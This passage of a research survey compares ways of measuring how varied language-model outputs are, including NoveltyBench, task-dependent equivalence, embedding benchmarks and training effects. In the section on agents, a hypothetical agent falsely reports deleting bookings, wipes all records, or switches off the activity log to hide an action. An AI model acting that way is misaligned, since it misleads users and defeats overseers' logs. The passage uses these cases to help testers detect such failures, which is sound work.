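Small models generally gave more distinct responses than large ones from the same family. Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 at its smallest size and 3.25 and 3.03 at the larger ones. The pattern was less regular in Llama 3, where the largest model scored 3.20 and the second largest 2.49. Models that gave more distinct responses did not always have higher utility. The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct responses of all 20 models, at 6.74, but its utility was only 2.81, lower than that of a larger Llama model with 5.24 distinct responses.

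Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 handwritten prompts, and their answers were more diverse than those of the three leading comparison models. The models roughly matched the researchers' diversity when they could see their own earlier answers and had to give a different one. This compares eight people who each answered once with one model that answered eight times. Zhang and colleagues note that a single person asked repeatedly for the best car would probably keep naming the same one.

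In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a similar rule but different prompts. They sampled ten responses each from six models, including GPT-6-Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and found averages of 2.30 to 3.67 distinct responses. These averages can't be compared with the 2025 ones to show a trend, because a different program sorted the responses and Tan and colleagues kept only prompts that had drawn varied answers in a trial. They also report the entropy of the classes, because distinct-k ignores how evenly the responses are spread across them.

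### Inconsistent classes

Comparing a new response with only one member of each class saves time, but it is safe only if the rule is transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Kuhn and colleagues rely on this property explicitly, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes all measures that sort answers by meaning as depending on it. A trained classifier's judgements of mutual entailment are not guaranteed to be transitive, although perfect judgements would be.

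Suppose review A describes a breakfast, review C describes a birthday party, and review B describes a breakfast at a birthday party. A classifier might match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If the program always compares a new reply with the first member of each class, the result depends on the order:

- If B comes first, A and C both match it, and there is one class.
- If A comes first, C does not match it, and there are two classes, with B in the same class as A.
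- If C comes first, there are again two classes, but B is in the same class as C.

NoveltyBench compares a new reply with a random member of an existing class, so the same replies can form one class on one run and two on the next, even in the same order.

Functional equivalence can fail to be transitive even if every judgement is correct. In a series of ten reviews, each might differ from the one before by a detail too small to interest anyone, while the first and last differ substantially. Equivalence can also depend on which response the user reads first. A user who has read "in 1998" may benefit from "on 1 October 1998", but a user who has read the full date gains nothing from the year alone.

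Classifier errors also build up, because each new reply goes through several comparisons. If a classifier misjudged 20% of pairs, independently each time, it would sort ten replies that are all different into about 5.5 classes on average, and ten equivalent replies into about two. NoveltyBench's averages run from 1.76 to 6.74, which is outside that range at both ends, so its real errors must be rarer or less evenly spread. They are probably concentrated on difficult pairs. Still, the calculation shows that accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to the accuracy of the count.

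Another method is to show a language model all the responses at once and ask it to sort them into groups, as Tan and colleagues did. The groups then can't contradict each other. *Calibrated?* (2026) uses this method on answers to medical questions, but acknowledges that several groupings may be valid, depending on phrasing and level of abstraction. The researchers checked 50 of the groups by hand and found that the answers within each were similar. This check would miss equivalent answers that had been put in different groups.

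### Rules that depend on the task

Using one definition of equivalence for every prompt may be a mistake. For mathematics problems, *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) treats two responses as the same if their final answers are equal, whatever the reasoning. This suits a study of whether models agree on the answer, but a teacher looking for several ways to explain a problem would also need to compare the reasoning.

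In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue that the task determines what kind of difference matters and whether difference is desirable. They divide tasks into eight categories.

| Task | Example | What makes two responses different |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing; the answer should stay the same |
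| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | A different correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll a six-sided die | A different outcome |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | A different method |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable, low-energy room | A different solution or method |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | A different factual perspective |
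| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Different creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | A different view |

The first category is included because more diversity can be harmful when a question has one correct answer. When Jain and colleagues used general methods for increasing diversity on such questions, the models gave two different answers on average, at least one of which had to be wrong. With instructions written for this category, three commercial models gave only one answer.

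To find out whether the categories match people's intuitions, the researchers asked 22 people to label 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as the same or different. Half of the participants were told only to mark responses that a user would find meaningfully different. The other half saw the definition for the relevant category. The researchers left out mathematics problems because the participants lacked the background to judge them. The two groups' majority labels correlated at 0.90, so people who had never seen the categories drew largely the same distinctions.

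Jain and colleagues then compared automatic measures with labels from people who had only the general instruction. Language models given the category definitions correlated with those labels at 0.90 to 0.94. Embedding distance reached 0.78, vocabulary difference 0.63 and the NoveltyBench classifier 0.60. The classifier did especially badly on questions with several correct answers, where its correlation was 0.13, although they are one of the four groups in its own benchmark.

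The test was small, with 15 pairs per category, and it somewhat favoured the taxonomy because two of the three methods for producing the pairs prompted GPT-4o to vary its responses in the way the taxonomy describes. Many of the pairs were therefore likely to differ in the same respects that the guided models were told to look for.

A task-dependent rule also needs someone to decide what the task is. Three commercial models chose the same category as the researchers for 82% to 86% of prompts, but two small open models did so for only 56% and 46%. The café request could count as creative writing or as a request for an opinion. Under Jain and colleagues' instructions for creative writing, a change of tone is a relevant difference, so a gushing version and a dry version of the breakfast story could count as two responses. NoveltyBench treats tone as a surface feature and would count them as one.

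### Stating which differences matter

Rios-Sialer asks researchers to state which differences they are measuring rather than search for a universal notion of diversity. Each difference is called a "structure" and has a function that scores any text from 0 to 1 by how strongly the text shows it. The difference between two texts is the root mean square of the differences between their scores on the chosen structures.

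For the café replies, a safety tester might choose the structures "contains a refusal" and "contains false testimony". A plain refusal scores (1, 0), and the breakfast and birthday reviews both score (0, 1). The refusal is therefore at distance 1 from each review, and the reviews are at distance 0 from each other. If the tester adds "mentions breakfast" as a third structure, the distance between the reviews rises to 0.58.

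Rios-Sialer tried the framework on Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking for about 200 short love stories about a nurse. Three language models scored the stories on four structures, and the average scores were 0.73 for a female nurse, 0.02 for a male nurse, 0.99 for a different-sex couple and 0 for a same-sex couple. The stories might still have differed in plot, setting and wording, so a general measure could have rated them as diverse without revealing this pattern.

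Naming the structures makes a claim easier to check, but it doesn't make the choice of structures correct. Each added structure changes the distances, including those between texts that score the same on it. If the tester adds two structures on which the refusal and the breakfast review agree, the distance between them falls from 1 to 0.71. A distance is therefore hard to interpret without the full list of structures.

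*GENIE* (2026) avoids this dilution by scoring each feature separately. It measures how new a text is compared with a stated collection of other texts. A language model first lists the features that matter for a task. For stories, *GENIE* uses characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style. A model then writes questions about the prompt, such as where the story takes place, and assigns each question to a feature. The novelty of a story's setting is the average difference between its answers to the setting questions and the answers found in the other stories. Each story gets six scores, so it can score low on plot and high on setting.

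The researchers tested this by having a model change one feature at a time in 100 stories, for example by moving a story to a lunar colony. They also had it paraphrase each story without changing the content. A good measure of content should change with the edits but not with the paraphrases. The table shows how much *GENIE* and a score based on the NoveltyBench classifier changed, in standard deviations.

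| Change to the story | GENIE | NoveltyBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Perspective | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Plot | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Setting | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Social atmosphere | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Style | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Paraphrase only | 0.03 | 0.69 |

NoveltyBench's classifier responded more to a paraphrase than to any change of content, although paraphrases do not count under the definition of functional equivalence. So even when a rule is sensible, a classifier trained to apply it can end up applying a different one. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the classifier is meant for shorter responses than these stories. The researchers have tested *GENIE* only on stories, and edits to plot, perspective and social atmosphere often changed other features too. *GENIE*'s scores also depend on a suitable comparison collection. One prompting method seemed to produce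 the most novel stories, but they were about 100 words long, while the stories in the collection averaged 488.

### Labels for behaviour

All these rules concern what a response says or offers. Safety testers usually want to know what the model did, so they need different labels. The simplest label records whether the model refused or complied, perhaps with a middle category like Larsen's for partial compliance. A tester can add the type of harm, such as false testimony or the release of private information, and its severity.

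These labels describe different aspects of a reply, and a count of behaviours depends on which ones the tester uses. With only refusal and compliance, there are two classes. With full and partial compliance, ten types of harm and four levels of severity, there are 80 classes of unsafe reply plus one for refusals. A sample of 50 replies could not cover all 81, so finding a low share of them would be little evidence about the model.

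A reply can cause several types of harm at once, so a tester who labels replies by type of harm must either make a class for each combination or count the reply more than once. Severity labels have an order, which is lost if the tester only checks whether two labels are equal. Publishing the street where someone lives is closer to publishing the full address than to publishing a first name, but this check treats all three as equally different. Disparity captures how far apart the replies are, which variety leaves out.

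A rule about usefulness can count two responses as the same when a rule about safety counts them as different, and vice versa. Suppose the tester samples a seventh café reply that repeats the breakfast story but adds the owner's home address.

| Replies | Use to someone who wants a review | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Refusal | None |
| 3 and 4 | Breakfast review | False testimony |
| 5 | Birthday review | False testimony |
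| 6 | Template | False testimony |
| 7 | Breakfast review | False testimony and release of private information |

The usefulness rule separates the breakfast and birthday reviews, but the safety rule groups them together. The usefulness rule groups reply 7 with replies 3 and 4, because someone who already has the breakfast review does not need it again, but the safety rule puts reply 7 in a different class from those two. The usefulness rule gives four classes and the safety rule gives three, and neither grouping is a finer version of the other. A tester who removed duplicates using only the usefulness rule might throw away the one reply that revealed an address.

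### Actions by agents

An agent is a language model that can use tools, which are programs for tasks such as searching, sending email or editing files. Its written reply may be the least important part of its behaviour. Suppose a café owner asks an agent to delete last year's bookings, and a tester runs the request four times. Every run ends with the same message: "I deleted last year's bookings and left the rest."

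| Run | Tools used | Change to the bookings | Is the message true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List, then delete | Last year's are gone | Yes |
| 2 | Delete | Last year's are gone | Yes |
| 3 | Delete | All are gone | No |
| 4 | None | None | No |

A measure based only on the text would count all four runs as the same response. Sorting the runs by the tools used gives three classes, and so does sorting by the change to the bookings, but the classes are different. Sorting by tools puts run 2, which did what the owner wanted, with run 3, which deleted all the records, because those runs differ in the instructions the agent passed to the delete tool. Sorting by whether the message was true gives two classes, and puts run 3 with the run that deleted nothing.

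Comparing the state of the system before and after a run can miss harm, even though it seems the most direct way to judge what an agent did. An agent working in a booking system might email the customer list to a stranger and leave the bookings untouched, so the tester has to decide how much of the outside world to record. An agent might also switch off the activity log, do something it should not, and switch the log back on, so that the log setting is the same at the end as at the start. To catch this, the tester needs the sequence of actions as well as the final state. But comparing full sequences would count two runs as different behaviours even if they differed only in the order of harmless steps.

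### One rule or many?

A universal rule would make studies comparable. If every research team writes its own rule, one team may count four kinds of failure where another counts two, and a team can pick the rule that gives the number it hoped for. Jain and colleagues' user study also suggests that a common standard is possible. Participants who received no definition for the task agreed with each other about 90% of the time and made nearly the same judgements as those who received one. One could argue that they all used a single rule, whether a user would care about the difference, and applied it differently depending on the task.

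However, everyone in that study judged responses to ordinary requests from the point of view of the person asking, not of a third party such as the café owner whose address appears in reply 7. The usefulness and safety rules conflict on that reply even if every judgement is correct, so a better classifier would not resolve the conflict.

If a universal rule separated two replies whenever any purpose required it, every text would eventually end up in its own class, because there is always another purpose to consider. The count would then just be the number of texts. For the seven café replies, combining usefulness and harm gives five classes. A review site that detects fake reviews by their wording would also need to separate replies 3 and 4, which tell the same story in different words.

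The rule therefore has to depend on the purpose, but a team may still choose whichever rule is convenient. It can reduce this risk by fixing the rule before sampling, publishing examples of response pairs that the rule counts as the same and as different, and using the same rule for every model it compares. If the team also keeps the original replies and records of the agents' actions, other researchers can sort them again for a different purpose.

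## How well do the measures detect the differences they are meant to detect?

Researchers can test a diversity measure by checking whether it gives higher scores to sets of texts known to be more diverse. It is hard to establish which sets are more diverse. Studies have relied on the temperature setting, instructions to human writers, ratings by people or language models, and the topics of Wikipedia articles. A measure can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

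### Wording and content

Tevet and Berant (2020) introduced this kind of test for generated text in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. They varied something that should affect diversity and calculated its Spearman correlation with each measure, which compares two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the measure ranks the sets in the true order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

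Both tests used three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a sentence from its first three words. In the first test, language models wrote sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. In the second, each person wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content, then chose one and rephrased it five times. When the question was what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes, the first set included "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while the second said in five ways that little had happened. The wording varies in both sets, so a measure has to respond to content to tell them apart.

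Other people then rated each set's diversity from 1 to 5, and Tevet and Berant averaged ten ratings per set. The table gives the correlations for these ratings, for distinct-n (averaged over sequences of one to five words), and for the mean pairwise distance between embeddings.

| Test | Task | Distinct-n | Embedding distance | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Story ending | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
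| Temperature | Reddit reply | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Temperature | Three-word prompt | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Content | Story ending | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Content | Reddit reply | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Content | Three-word prompt | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n followed temperature most closely but was the worst at detecting differences in content, where human ratings were best. The correlations in the two halves of the table can't be compared directly, because the content test has only two levels of diversity. Even a measure that separated them perfectly would get a correlation of only about 0.87, unless it gave many sets the same score, so the 0.85 for human ratings of story endings is nearly perfect. With the best possible cut-off, human ratings sorted 95% of the story sets correctly, compared with 90% for embedding distance and 77% for distinct-n, where guessing would get 50%.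 Reddit replies were harder to sort, with 81%, 79% and 67% correct in the same order.

Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text and not its content. They inferred this indirectly, from the finding that temperature most strongly affects the measure that is worst at detecting content. The correlation with human ratings may also be weaker because high temperatures make text less coherent. In pilot studies, people gave low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written. Tevet and Berant told later raters to ignore quality, but it is hard to know how well the raters did so. Human ratings still rose with temperature, so temperature probably had some effect on content too. The study used early models such as GPT-2, and the balance between temperature's effects on form and content may be different in current models.

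*Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) later tested a new measure on the same Reddit replies. Each pair of replies that contradict each other raises the score, each pair in which one entails the other lowers it, and other pairs don't count. This measure had a correlation of 0.62 with content but only 0.44 with temperature. A version that treated the other pairs as different had a correlation of 0.24 with content and 0.72 with temperature. The first version's correlation with content was close to those of human ratings (0.63) and embedding distance (0.59), and the margins of error overlapped. Contradiction is a natural sign of diversity in replies that agree or disagree with a comment, but it would be less useful for the café reviews, because a breakfast story and a birthday story don't contradict each other.

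Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, found a flaw in some of the human-written sets. Their measure uses a language model to calculate how unpredictable each response remains when the others are in the model's input. If the responses repeat each other, the later ones become easy to predict. But the writers had often chosen an unusually dramatic ending to rephrase, so the low-diversity sets were hard to predict for a reason unrelated to diversity. Khoriaty and colleagues also reject temperature as a standard for meaningful diversity, even though the simplest version of their measure correlated with it at 0.93 on the three-word prompts.

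### Labels from a language model

Human ratings are expensive, so some researchers use a language model as the judge. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) tested 12 measures on sets of four sentences that had to combine given words, such as "walk", "dog" and "park". They made some sets less diverse by replacing sentences with paraphrases. They also made low-quality sets by asking for nonsense, shuffling the nouns in each sentence, or shuffling all the words.

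GPT-4o judged the diversity of each set by rating it from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged five ratings per set and counted the set with the higher average in each pair as more diverse. They used ratings because GPT-4o was unreliable at choosing between two sets directly. It chose the second set 87% of the time, even though the order was random.

The table shows how often five of the measures agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the sentences, and both sets in a pair had the same quality level.

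| Measure | Agreement on normal sets | Agreement on low-quality sets |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, up to three words | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Distinct-4 | 61.7% | 65.9% |
| Mean pairwise distance | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| Mean distance to nearest neighbour | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| Vendi score with embeddings | 80.2% | 81.1% |

Self-BLEU did about as well as mean pairwise distance on normal sentences but much worse than chance on low-quality ones. Shuffling the words of a sentence breaks up the sequences it shares with other sentences, so Self-BLEU scores scrambled text as highly diverse. On a reversed scale, where higher means more diverse, its average rose from 79.5 for normal sets to 96.8 for fully scrambled ones. The Vendi score in the table rose only from 2.67 to 2.72.

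Embedding measures had a less consistent advantage on two other datasets. When the task was to explain why a statement made no sense, all 12 measures agreed with GPT-4o on 74% to 77% of pairs. When the task was to describe how two concepts are related, embedding measures agreed with GPT-4o on 67% to 68% of pairs and word-based measures on 59% to 62%.

To check GPT-4o's labels, the researchers gave 70 pairs of sets to five annotators with linguistic training. On average, each annotator agreed with GPT-4o on 80.6% of the pairs. The annotators also disagreed with each other fairly often. Their agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A measure that reproduced one annotator's choices would therefore match GPT-4o's labels only about 81% of the time. The best embedding measures reached roughly that level, so small differences between them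 probably don't mean much.

All 70 pairs contained normal sentences, so the result for low-quality sets, where the measures differed most, depends on GPT-4o alone. The researchers instructed GPT-4o not to count nonsense as diversity. This rule is sensible for most purposes, but it means the labels partly reflect the researchers' own definition of diversity.

Comparing automatic scores with each other has a similar problem, because two models may agree by making the same mistakes. Khoriaty and colleagues make this point about NoveltyBench, where a measure might match the labels only by making the same errors as the classifier that assigned them.

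Agreement between measures can also depend on whether researchers compare averages or single responses. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) scored about 58,000 creative responses for novelty, using a model judge, embeddings and word sequences. Average scores from the judge and the embeddings had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 conditions, but the two agreed much less about which of ten responses to the same prompt was the most novel. A measure that is good enough for comparing two prompting methods may therefore be poor at identifying a single novel response.

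That study also found that word-based diversity scores were close to their maximum once the judge's score reached 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, while embedding distance kept rising. But *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that neither kind of measure reliably detected differences in how models approached mathematics problems.

### Variety, balance and disparity

None of these tests shows which property of a set a measure responds to. EmbDivBench, a benchmark that Su and colleagues published in October 2026, tests this by changing variety, balance and disparity one at a time. It applies the four families of embedding measures, 21 measures in total, to collections of 10,000 items.

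| Property | What changes over the five levels |
|---|---|
| Variety | The number of categories rises from 10 to 50 |
| Balance | The items go from an equal split over 50 categories to half in one category and 30% in the next four |
| Disparity | The 50 categories come from 10 to 50 broader groups |

The researchers built five versions of every collection and calculated the Spearman correlation between the true order of the levels and the order of each measure's scores. With five levels, swapping two neighbouring levels lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9.

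One part of the benchmark uses simulated embeddings, which are random points in clusters whose number, size and spacing the researchers control. The other uses sentences from Wikipedia, with article topics as the categories and wider subject areas as the groups. On the simulated data, six measures, including the Vendi score, graph entropy and mean pairwise distance, had an average correlation of at least 0.9 for all three properties, with little variation between versions. No measure did this well on the Wikipedia sentences. For disparity, the log-determinant, a measure related to the volume that the embeddings span, had a correlation of 1.00 on the simulated data but only 0.24 on the Wikipedia sentences.

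The best measure in each family did reasonably well on Wikipedia when the researchers averaged its results for the three properties.

| Family | Best measure | Average correlation on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Graph entropy | 0.88 |
| Geometry | Cluster inertia | 0.85 |
| Distance | Mean distance to nearest neighbour | 0.82 |
| Distribution | Vendi score | 0.77 |

Cluster inertia groups the embeddings into clusters (200 in this test) and sums the squared distances from each text to the centre of its cluster. The worst measure overall was the area the embeddings enclose when reduced to two dimensions.

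Mean pairwise distance lost about half of its average correlation when the researchers moved from simulated data to Wikipedia, and they advise against using it. It probably did poorly on variety partly because each added category raises the mean distance by less than the one before. Going from 40 to 50 equally common, completely unrelated topics adds only 0.005, so the score can fall if the ten new topics are slightly closer to the rest.

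The result also depends on the embedding model. With MiniLM, the small model used for the main results, mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance. With Qwen3, a larger model, it was reasonable on both. With E5, another large model, it was strong on balance but weak on variety. Graph entropy's correlation for disparity fell from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with Qwen3. For disparity, Su and colleagues therefore recommend the length of the minimum spanning tree, whose correlation averaged 0.70 over the three models, compared with 0.61 for graph entropy. They recommend graph entropy for balance and as a general choice, and either tree length or nearest-neighbour distance for variety.

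No measure responded to just one property, so a tester can't tell from a higher score whether a collection gained categories, became more even or spread further apart. To find out, the tester still has to sort the texts into categories.

The Wikipedia labels are imperfect. One of the researchers checked 750 sentences and judged that 17.9% were not about their assigned topic. In the variety test, this error rate was 12% with 10 topics and between 20% and 28% with more topics. Su and colleagues found no statistically significant trend, but five levels are too few to rule one out. The disparity labels assume that topics from different subject areas are further apart, but this is not always true. For example, "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician" are closely related but belong to different areas.

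A larger problem for testers is that the benchmark's 10,000 Wikipedia sentences are not much like 50 replies to one prompt. Replies to the café request would all be about the same topic, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a measure could tell a fake review from a template.

EmbDivBench also tests only the order of the scores, not the size of the differences between them. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ideas from people with ideas from a language model. On a common scale, the gap in diversity was 2.4 to 3.3 times as large with one embedding measure as with measures based on categories. The study says this doesn't establish which gap is correct. Two measures can therefore both show that people are more diverse but give very different sizes for the gap.

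### Exact copies and human ratings

Language models often repeat themselves word for word, and measures differ in how they treat these copies. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) proposed *PLDiv*, a measure that ignores extra copies. In its basic form, it adds up the squared lengths of the links in the minimum spanning tree of the embeddings and divides by four. An exact copy adds nothing because its link has length zero.

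The researchers compared PLDiv with three other measures, including the Vendi score, on Tevet and Berant's model-written sets. PLDiv tracked both temperature and human ratings well on Reddit replies and three-word prompts, but other measures matched the human ratings better on story endings. The researchers then found exact copies in 118 of the 203 story sets, compared with 53 of the reply sets and 35 of the prompt sets.

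Copies seem to explain much of how people rated the stories. The number of unique responses in a story set correlated at 0.82 with the human ratings, so just counting different strings would have done very well. A high correlation on this task may therefore be good evidence that a measure detects copies but little evidence that it detects differences in content.

When Ba and colleagues kept only the 85 story sets with no copies, PLDiv had the highest correlation with human ratings for all five embedding models. Its correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for the Vendi score. This is weak evidence that PLDiv is better, because the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the first results and because, with 85 sets, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% margin of error of more than 0.1. Both measures scored the same sets, so their errors partly cancel, but the gap between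 their correlations was never larger than about 0.03.

In another test, the researchers replaced part of a collection of 400 instructions with close neighbours of the instructions that remained. PLDiv followed the share of original instructions more closely than the other measures. But its score fell by only 20% when they replaced three quarters of the collection, so it can't be used to estimate that share. The replacements were also only moderately similar to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for random instructions of the same type.

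In a third test, the researchers took 90 mathematics problems with two correct solutions each and gradually replaced the steps of one solution with paraphrases of the other. They represented the two solutions as paths from the same question to the same answer, forming a loop. A version of PLDiv that detects loops fell by 60%, while the Vendi score fell by 4%. The loop version also better predicted how many steps had changed. The Vendi score fell at least as consistently, however, dropping on 88 of the 90 problems compared with 86 for the loop version.

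Human ratings are an imperfect standard even when there are no copies. Tevet and Berant found that people struggled to rate sets of more than ten responses. Comparing responses in pairs cost three times as much as rating whole sets, and the resulting scores followed temperature less closely (0.74 against 0.81 for the Reddit replies).

The quality of responses can also affect how diverse people rate them. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people rated sets of five stories produced by three training methods. One method did relatively worse on diversity in these ratings than in the automatic scores, possibly because people were reluctant to call a set of poor stories diverse. This bias could be serious for a safety tester, because a badly written reply can still reveal a new kind of failure.

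People may also find it hard to judge form and content separately. When Tevet and Berant asked raters to judge only form, the ratings still correlated with content (0.35 to 0.56), although the writers had tried to vary the wording in every set. The raters may have failed to follow the instructions, or they may have been right, because it is nearly impossible to change what a text says without changing its words. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate 90 pairs of responses separately for overall similarity, meaning and form. Separate ratings let a researcher check which kind of similarity a measure follows, even if the ratings influence each other.

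### Do similar models fail together?

Another way to test a measure is to see whether it predicts something that matters in practice. For example, a language model that checks another's answers is of little use if both make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models that write similar text also fail together. They measured diversity between models, not between one model's replies to a prompt.

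The researchers collected about 190,000 responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured the distance between every pair of models in two ways. The first was the average cosine distance between the embeddings of their responses. The second used file compression. If two responses share many sequences of characters, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. To remove the effect of using the same characters, the researchers repeated the compression calculation with the contents of each response shuffled, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled version did not predict.

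The models then answered questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For every pair of models, the researchers calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases where at least one was wrong. They corrected this for chance and for wrong answers that most models give. A corrected score of 0 means the pair gave the same wrong answer no more often than expected.

| Result | Embedding distance | Compression distance |
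|---|---|---|
| Correlation with shared failure, allowing for the models' ability | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Correlation after also allowing for the other distance | 0.16 | −0.22 |
| Average shared failure in the lowest band of distances | 0.141 | 0.167 |
| Average shared failure in the highest band of distances | 0.139 | 0.086 |

Pairs of models that were far apart by compression distance shared about half as many failures as pairs that were close together. Embedding distance made almost no difference. After the researchers controlled for ability and embedding distance, the correlation between compression distance and shared failures was negative on all ten benchmarks, although on six of them the margin of error included zero. The two distances are strongly correlated (0.79), and the positive correlation of 0.16 for embedding distance describes only the part of embedding distance that compression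 distance does not predict, so it doesn't mean that differences in meaning cause shared failures.

This test doesn't require anyone to judge which texts are different. The study also measured distance on one set of responses and failure on another, so the result can't come from comparing the same texts twice. However, the correlation of −0.22 is weak, and it depends on the adjustment for scrambled text. Without that adjustment, models that were further apart by compression shared slightly more failures. The study also doesn't identify the cause. Models with similar training data might share both writing habits and gaps in knowledge.

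The comparison may also underrate embeddings in general, because it measured embedding distances with a version of MiniLM, and EmbDivBench shows that a measure's results can change with the embedding model. The failures were wrong answers to test questions, so a developer checking whether two models share an unsafe behaviour would have to repeat the test with failures of that kind.

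## Does training narrow what models say, and do diversity rewards widen it?

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining on a very large collection of documents produces a base model, which continues text in the manner of those documents. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good replies. Preference tuning makes the kinds of reply that people prefer more probable, often through reinforcement learning. Many researchers believe that the later stages make a model's answers more alike, an effect they call diversity collapse. The evidence depends heavily on how they measure diversity.

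### Human feedback and the quality threshold

In an influential early test, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts (*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, 2023). After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the summaries of a post were much less varied than after supervised fine-tuning alone, both in wording and by embedding distance. A third measure, based on entailment and contradiction, showed no meaningful difference. The researchers also saw no meaningful difference in initial tests on models that follow general instructions, possibly because the measures suit short texts.

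None of these measures checks whether the outputs are any good. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that only variety among acceptable outputs is useful, and call this effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form, for K outputs to one prompt, it is

Effective semantic diversity = (number of different valid outputs) / K

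They applied the idea to 108 programming tasks that each describe an input but leave open what the program should do with it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a result each time. Two valid programs are the same if they return the same results on all the inputs, however different their code looks. No human or model has to judge this. No such test exists for stories, so for 100 story prompts, a language model rated each story's quality and how similar pairs of stories were.

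The table compares supervised fine-tuning with preference tuning for models from the same families, with 32 outputs per prompt. The numbers are effect sizes, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the preference-tuned models scored higher.

| Measure | All programs | Valid programs only | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | 0.97 | – | 2.36 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.77 | −1.31 | 1.54 |
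| Difference in wording | −0.83 | −0.05 | 1.48 |
| Difference in content, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −1.39 | −2.39 |

The last row uses code embeddings for programs and the judge's ratings for stories. Preference tuning narrows the output in every column by that measure, but widens it when measured by effective semantic diversity, as long as invalid programs stay in the sample.

Preference tuning can narrow a model's wording while increasing its useful variety. Suppose a café owner asks a model for a slogan ten times. Before tuning, three replies are usable slogans, each with a different idea, and seven are rambling texts that share hardly any words. After tuning, nine replies are usable slogans with five ideas between them, and most of them start with "Your daily". The replies now share more words and the usable slogans repeat each other more, but the owner has five usable ideas instead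 of three. Shypula and colleagues found the same pattern in the programs. Preference-tuned models wrote more duplicates among their valid programs, but so many more of their programs were valid that the total variety still rose.

The stories' wording, by contrast, became more varied while their ideas became more alike, so preference tuning doesn't always narrow wording.

The size of the gain also depends on how the formula treats quality. For a pair of stories, the formula multiplies their two quality scores by a measure of how different the stories are. If both quality scores double from 0.4 to 0.8 while the difference falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the pair's score rises from 0.13 to 0.32, so a gain in quality can outweigh a loss of variety.

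For programs, Shypula and colleagues averaged over pairs instead of using the simple count, because the share of unique programs depends on how many valid ones there are. In the published formula, a pair scores 0 if both programs are invalid or if both are valid and behave the same, and 1 otherwise, so a pair with one working and one broken program counts as different. A model that writes the same working program three times and 29 broken ones scores 0.18, while a model that writes it 16 times and 16 broken ones scores 0.52, although each has produced only one distinct working program. The simple count would give both models 1/32. Some of the measured gain in programming may come from the pairwise rule.

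A safety tester could use the simple count to measure how many different unsafe replies a model gives, instead of valid ones. A higher score could then mean the model fails more often or its failures are more varied, so the tester would need to report frequency and variety separately.

### Larger models and narrower stories

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with the instruction-following versions that their developers released. The models wrote stories that began "Once upon a time", and another model labelled each story on eight attributes, including its location, genre and main character's name. The researchers then averaged the entropy of the labels across the attributes. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-following models generally wrote less varied ones. Asking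 for several different stories at once raised the entropy but did not close the gap between the two kinds of model.

In the researchers' own training runs, the models that fitted the fine-tuning examples most closely wrote the least varied stories, and adding more examples reduced variety further. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning already narrows a model, so a comparison that starts from a fine-tuned model, as Kirk and colleagues' does, can miss part of the loss of variety.

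Shypula and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models generally had more effective semantic diversity. The two results are compatible because entropy does not measure quality, and Springer and colleagues describe many base-model outputs as poor or off topic.

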